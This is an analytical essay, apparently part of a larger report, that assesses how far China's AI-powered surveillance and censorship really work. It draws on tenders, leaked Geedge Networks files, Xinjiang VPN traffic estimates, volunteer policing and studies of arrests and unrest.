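The clearest advance is in searching video. Olcott (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* that Hikvision's latest products let police find footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat". Older systems could search automatically only if the police already had a picture. Searching by description is a much safer use of AI than predicting terrorism, because an officer can look at the footage and dismiss a wrong result within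 seconds.

Hikvision and Huawei also sell systems that issue alerts about crowds forming, erratic driving or people lingering by bridges, who may be suicidal. An officer can check for a crowd by looking at the screen, too, but it is harder to work out why someone is standing on a bridge.

Olcott reviewed 12 tenders, with budgets ranging from just under 1 million to about 10 million renminbi per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 renminbi per camera. Analysts estimate that China spent 300 billion renminbi on the first generation of equipment. The much smaller budgets in these tenders suggest that police are adding AI to the existing network rather than rebuilding it.

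New AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep their existing cameras and replace only the servers between the cameras and the data centre. Some local governments are so short of money that they have paid Hikvision late or not at all. In 2024 the company withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge attributed the withdrawals to payment problems.

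Industry executives told Olcott that police in Hangzhou had already installed the upgrade and that it "saves a lot of time". The time saving is believable for video search. But Hangzhou is Hikvision's home city, and the only people vouching for the result work in the industry that sells the upgrade.

Olcott's description of the older network, with its fragmented software and limited AI functions, supports the doubts Batke and Ohlberg expressed in 2020. Companies selling upgrades have reason to criticize the old equipment, but Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College with no product to sell, reached a similar view. He called the old system reactive and poor at judging the intentions of people not already under explicit surveillance.

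Police have also begun adding large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to their systems. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "City Brain", a platform for managing city data. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only the month before Hangzhou's announcement, which left little time to find out how well any of this worked. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that generative AI was still at a fairly early stage in these systems.

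Xiangfang's modules needed linked data, which better models do not supply by themselves. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, describe AI as a workaround for a security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has brought under central authority but not unified. A language model may well help an officer make sense of messy records from several offices, but it cannot analyse a hotel booking that another office has not shared.

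### Geedge's attempt at prediction

Tenders and trade fairs show what companies promise customers. Files leaked in 2025 reveal internal discussions among researchers at one company, Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of the filtering system known as the Great Firewall. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) studied the minutes and progress reports of Geedge's research teams.

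The researchers were exploring how language models could combine intercepted internet traffic with location histories and social ties. They wanted to profile people deemed "harmful" and help anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom. In 2024 they wrote of "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that train and run large AI models. They then shifted towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts and the connections between them, while looking for ways to adapt models on the Nvidia chips they already had.

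Police can use a knowledge graph to find out who owns a phone and whom that person contacts, but the graph does not, on its own, predict what anyone will do. Geedge had fallen back on a tool that was, in that respect, like the multivariate module that Xiangfang's police wanted in 2017. In *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, Barnes (2026) writes that the company struggled to develop predictive surveillance while US restrictions were in place.

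Benson and Goldstein credit US export controls on chips with slowing the work, and they recommend stricter ones. The timing fits their explanation, and the researchers' own words support it. But a lack of chips was probably not the only obstacle. Even with more computing power, attacks would still be rare and old case files would still be biased, and a company might choose a knowledge graph anyway because it is cheap and easy to check.

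The files also stop in 2024. Geedge or its competitors may have made progress since then, particularly now that they can adapt capable Chinese models. Benson and Goldstein say that current capabilities remain unclear and that predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope.

### Where language models already help

Censoring posts is an easier task for AI than predicting a person's behaviour, because the post is already there to read. Batke and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argue in *The Future of the Locknet* that language models will make censorship substantially cheaper. The chapter is from their 2025 study of the "Locknet", their name for China's internet censorship system as a whole. Older filters looked for banned keywords. A language model can judge a word by the paragraph around it, or by a discussion that has run for days, so platforms need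 fewer people for second checks. Small companies benefit most, since they could least afford large teams of censors.

Batke and Edelson still expect platforms to need some human reviewers, because internet users keep giving words new meanings, partly to get around the censors, and the government keeps changing what it wants removed.

Ryan and colleagues found the same division of labour in more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. AI now does much of the censoring, while people supply cultural and political judgement. Ryan and colleagues expect technical progress to shrink that human role further. They are probably right about new slang, which better models can work out from context. But even a model that reads perfectly can't apply the Party's new orders until someone supplies them.

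## Can an incomplete system still control people?

People in China may have little chance of avoiding the authorities even if the cameras are badly linked and the software is poor. Batke and Ohlberg made this point in 2020, but readers miss it if they quote only the line about the missing panopticon. ChinaFile ranked China's surveillance as perhaps the most invasive in the world and wrote that the system's designers "don't require every available cutting-edge predictive technology" to make it work.

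The report also discusses Xu Zhiyong, the lawyer whom the authorities caught in hiding in 2020. Facial recognition may have identified him on one of his outings, but a neighbour could also have reported a stranger, or officers could have followed a friend. To prove that facial recognition led to the arrest, a researcher would need police records showing that officers acted on an alert, and would have to rule out an earlier tip. The police have little reason to publish such records, and the people they arrest seldom learn how the police found them. Maya Wang told ChinaFile that, outside Xinjiang, it is hard to find anyone who knows these systems caught them.

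The case is therefore not evidence for or against the software. It shows that the authorities could, by some means, find a careful man who had left his phone behind, but not how often they succeed, because fugitives who are still hiding don't make the news.

### People do much of the watching

Under grid management, which Chinese cities began to pilot in the mid-2000s, local governments divide neighbourhoods into small units and pay a worker to watch each one. In 2016 a former mayor of Guangzhou said a worker responsible for 200 families could know roughly who lived there within a month, basic facts about each family within three months, and every family member within six. Such a worker can notice a newcomer without a shared database.

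In ChinaFile's *The Police's Strength Is Limited, but the People's Strength Is Boundless* (2024), Batke describes two newer groups that help the police. Official "vigilantes" are volunteers who patrol under police guidance, and "safety promotion associations" do similar work. Batke argues that the police need this help because they have too few officers and too little money. China's internal security budget is large, but it also pays for paramilitary troops, prosecutors and courts, and central limits on local government staff stop many stations from hiring more officers.

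Guangdong's public security department claimed in late 2022 that 670,000 people had registered with nearly 200 such associations. That is one in every 190 residents, and more than three times the size of the province's regular police force. The figure counts registrations rather than hours worked. Many volunteers direct traffic, try to prevent drownings or settle quarrels between neighbours, but the vigilantes of Shangrao, a city in Jiangxi, also recruited ride-hailing drivers to report "clues" while they worked.

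Contracts from Nancun, a township in Guangzhou, gave the local association more political work. It was to persuade petitioners in Beijing to come home and, during sensitive periods, to watch the township's key persons 24 hours a day, which requires no facial recognition. The township had 24 key persons in 2021. Assigning one watcher to each around the clock would take 72 eight-hour shifts a day, which a township might manage for a few weeks but hardly all year. Nancun's government spent more than 9 million renminbi on the association between 2020 and 2023.

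The contracts don't show how well the association did its work. The criminologist Børge Bakken told ChinaFile that untrained people doing police work would be corrupt and chaotic. Some localities reported less crime after forming associations, but volunteers who settle incidents themselves may also keep them out of police records.

Police who are weak overall can still be good at political control. Scoggins (2016), in *Policing China*, drew on 22 months of fieldwork in eight cities, including interviews with front-line officers. The officers struggled with theft, drugs and violent crime, but said they handled protest well. Scoggins attributes the difference to central officials, who redirected scarce resources to protest control and took authority over it from local actors. The officers were partly judging their own success, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it only for protest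 while admitting they struggled with other crime.

### What people believe about the cameras

A camera that nobody monitors can deter people as long as they can't tell, just as Bentham's prison relies on inmates not knowing when the guard is looking. Xiao Qiang, who studies technology and human rights at the University of California, Berkeley, told ChinaFile that people who know the government collects their data internalise fear and censor themselves on the messaging app WeChat. Darren Byler said that in Xinjiang rumours "extend the reach of the surveillance system" because they make people think it is better than it is.

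These are experts' judgements, and it is hard to measure how much fear changes behaviour. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, 57 percent of respondents worried that facial recognition could track their whereabouts, but about two thirds agreed it had made places such as stations and shopping areas safer. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and a worried person does not necessarily act differently. Byler also thought most people outside Xinjiang either didn't notice the surveillance or felt safer because of it. Deterrence is probably strongest among Uyghurs and people who have already been in trouble with the police.

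Fear also causes problems for the authorities. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that AI trained on a fearful population learns from evasive and censored signals. If a woman stops writing what she thinks, software can't find her opinions in her messages. Officials sometimes prefer surveillance to go unnoticed. Several notices that ChinaFile reviewed asked for equipment that could collect information without disturbing daily life, or that staff could control remotely to hide its use. Hidden cameras may record more natural behaviour, but they can't frighten people who don't know about them.

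### Censorship that tolerates leaks

In their study of the "Locknet", Batke and Edelson describe a filter on foreign internet traffic that is meant to be "good enough". They trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. The filter estimates how likely a connection is to be forbidden instead of inspecting all traffic thoroughly, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to block the connection. The designers expect some forbidden traffic to get through and accept this because the method needs little enough computing power to run a billion times a day.

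The censors make similar trade-offs with new technology. They waited years before adding equipment to deal with HTTPS, the encryption that most websites now use. But they blocked a tool called ESNI entirely once they recognised that it could hide which site a user was visiting. Blocking such a tool causes little disruption if few people use it yet.

How much a gap in China's internet censorship matters depends on how many people get through it. They usually use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's real destination from the censor. Earlier estimates of VPN use in China ranged from 3 to 30 percent of internet users. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) narrowed that range using files leaked from Geedge Networks, which had monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang during a field test in 2022 and 2023.

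They analysed Geedge's weekly reports from January to July 2023, which covered two of the region's three main carriers, China Unicom and China Mobile. One week in January was missing. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4 percent of all traffic crossing Xinjiang's borders, and never reached 6 percent. Geedge also tracked a list of foreign apps, most of them blocked in China. These generally made up less than 1 percent of the foreign traffic, or less than about 0.04 percent of the total. The five most popular domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the top five foreign apps on the list, and carried 1,000 times as much data.

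Batke and Edelson estimated the number of VPN users by counting internet addresses. Because one person might use several apps, they used only the figure for the most popular, Google, which about 48,000 addresses contacted on an average day. They assumed that the two carriers handled about half the region's traffic, so they doubled the figure and rounded it up to 100,000, or 0.4 percent of a population of 25 million. They treated that share as a minimum and the 4 percent of traffic that went abroad as a maximum, and concluded that the true share of VPN users was in the low single digits.

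Both limits are less certain than they seem. The average Google user exchanged only 1.7 megabytes a day, less than a search requires, and Batke and Edelson suspect that most of these connections failed. Some of the 48,000 therefore may not have had a working VPN. But Geedge could not see which sites people visited through black-market VPNs, so the count leaves those users out. Most of the people counted probably either failed to connect or used state-approved VPNs, which the authorities can monitor.

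The upper limit of 4 percent is a share of data, not of people. If VPN users sent only a fifth of their traffic abroad, 20 percent of the population could account for all of it. "Low single digits" is a reasonable judgement, but the traffic figures alone don't establish it.

Xinjiang is also unusual because the authorities there have severely punished people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones, so Batke and Edelson expect more VPN use in provinces such as Guangdong and Zhejiang. But the filter appeared to work in much the same way across the country, and they argue that even two or three times Xinjiang's rate would probably still be below 10 percent. Three times the rate would be below 10 percent only if Xinjiang's rate is about 3 percent or less. The reports also omit traffic that stayed inside the region, and including it would make the foreign share even smaller.

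In late May and early June 2023, the number of WhatsApp users on China Unicom grew by several orders of magnitude. At its peak the app accounted for about 2 percent of foreign traffic, or 0.1 percent of the total. Batke and Edelson don't know why, but suggest that a new tool may have briefly worked or that a technical change may have let more traffic through. Either way, many people wanted the app and the censors normally kept them from it. In 2020 Batke had argued that outsiders overestimated China's surveillance, but this evidence suggested that people who thought VPNs were widely used had underestimated its censorship.

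### Do arrests and protests change?

Researchers can measure how surveillance affects people by comparing places that had more of it with places that had less. The political scientist Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), starts from a problem that all dictators face. They don't know who their most determined opponents are, so they spend money on benefits for everyone to keep moderates from joining a protest. If surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

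Xu Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that counties completed at different times. Its first phase built population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) had finished it by 2005, and the rest finished later. Xu found that spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the prefectures that finished early, depending on the statistical method, and that welfare spending grew more slowly there.

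The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, Xu Xu found that pilot counties each had about 0.1 more detentions a year than other counties, or one for every ten counties. The average was 0.13 per county, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

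The list misses many prisoners. Comparing each county with its own past removes some of that bias, but not if cameras also changed how many arrests became known. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

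In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition by combining nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. Because unrest was a reason for buying AI, a simple comparison of unrest in places with more and less of it could not show whether the purchases worked.

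The economists used the weather instead, because police purchases can't change it. David Yang, one of them, explained at an event recorded in CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022) that good weather encourages large gatherings. The economists found that weather that usually brings more unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought a lot of AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger (a common measure of how much places differ) cut the weather's effect by a quarter. When the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras was larger by the same measure, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security agencies, such as schools and hospitals.

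The one-quarter reduction applies to the extra unrest associated with certain weather, not to all unrest. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways, because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. The economists counted contracts, not working systems. Police who kept protests out of the news would also look more successful, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

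These studies resolve some of the doubt about whether the equipment works. On average, surveillance seems to have led to more arrests and less unrest, which is better evidence of an effect than any tender. Neither study tested how accurately cameras identify faces or whether police could follow someone across the country.

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the effect came from police using the software rather than from people staying at home at the sight of cameras. Xu Xu's findings, by contrast, come largely from a period when facial recognition was rare. An official in Sichuan told Xu Xu in 2015 about a simpler tool that notified the local police when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. The police then sent officers to stop the journey.

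### Plans are not powers, and gaps are not freedom

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, sees data integration spreading from cities to whole regions but calls the panopticon "a work in progress". Information from Tibet must pass through layers of officials to reach Beijing, and the system needs human officers to knock on doors. Robots can't yet make arrests, but the Party hopes that robots and drones will take over more of the officers' work.

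Parts of the essay treat plans as existing capabilities. Weber writes that the Party can monitor more than 20 percent of the population on a single pair of screens, because two groups of neighbouring provinces and cities have begun to share data. Sharing some data falls far short of monitoring 283 million people, and one of the two groups includes Shanghai, whose police were still trying to merge their own districts' face files. It would be the same mistake to treat Harbin's 2017 tender for software to make predictions about "all people" as proof that its police could make such predictions. Such exaggeration may even help the authorities, if Byler is right that rumours make surveillance more effective.

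A surveillance system with gaps can still control people, though it is easy to mistake those gaps for weakness. A censorship filter that lets some material through can still keep most people from reading what they like, and police who can't solve burglaries may still stop a petitioner at the railway station. Scoggins also warns against the opposite mistake, in which observers look only at how well police control protest and conclude that the whole security state is strong.

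Weber's two examples of failure show where a system built around known targets can fall short. In November 2022, thousands of people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Two years later, tens of thousands of students took up cycling the 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but the numbers still surprised them, and they abruptly shut the rides down. The students weren't hiding, and there was no short list of key persons to watch. Nancun's volunteers could guard 24 people around the clock, but that would not have helped them predict how many students would join the rides.
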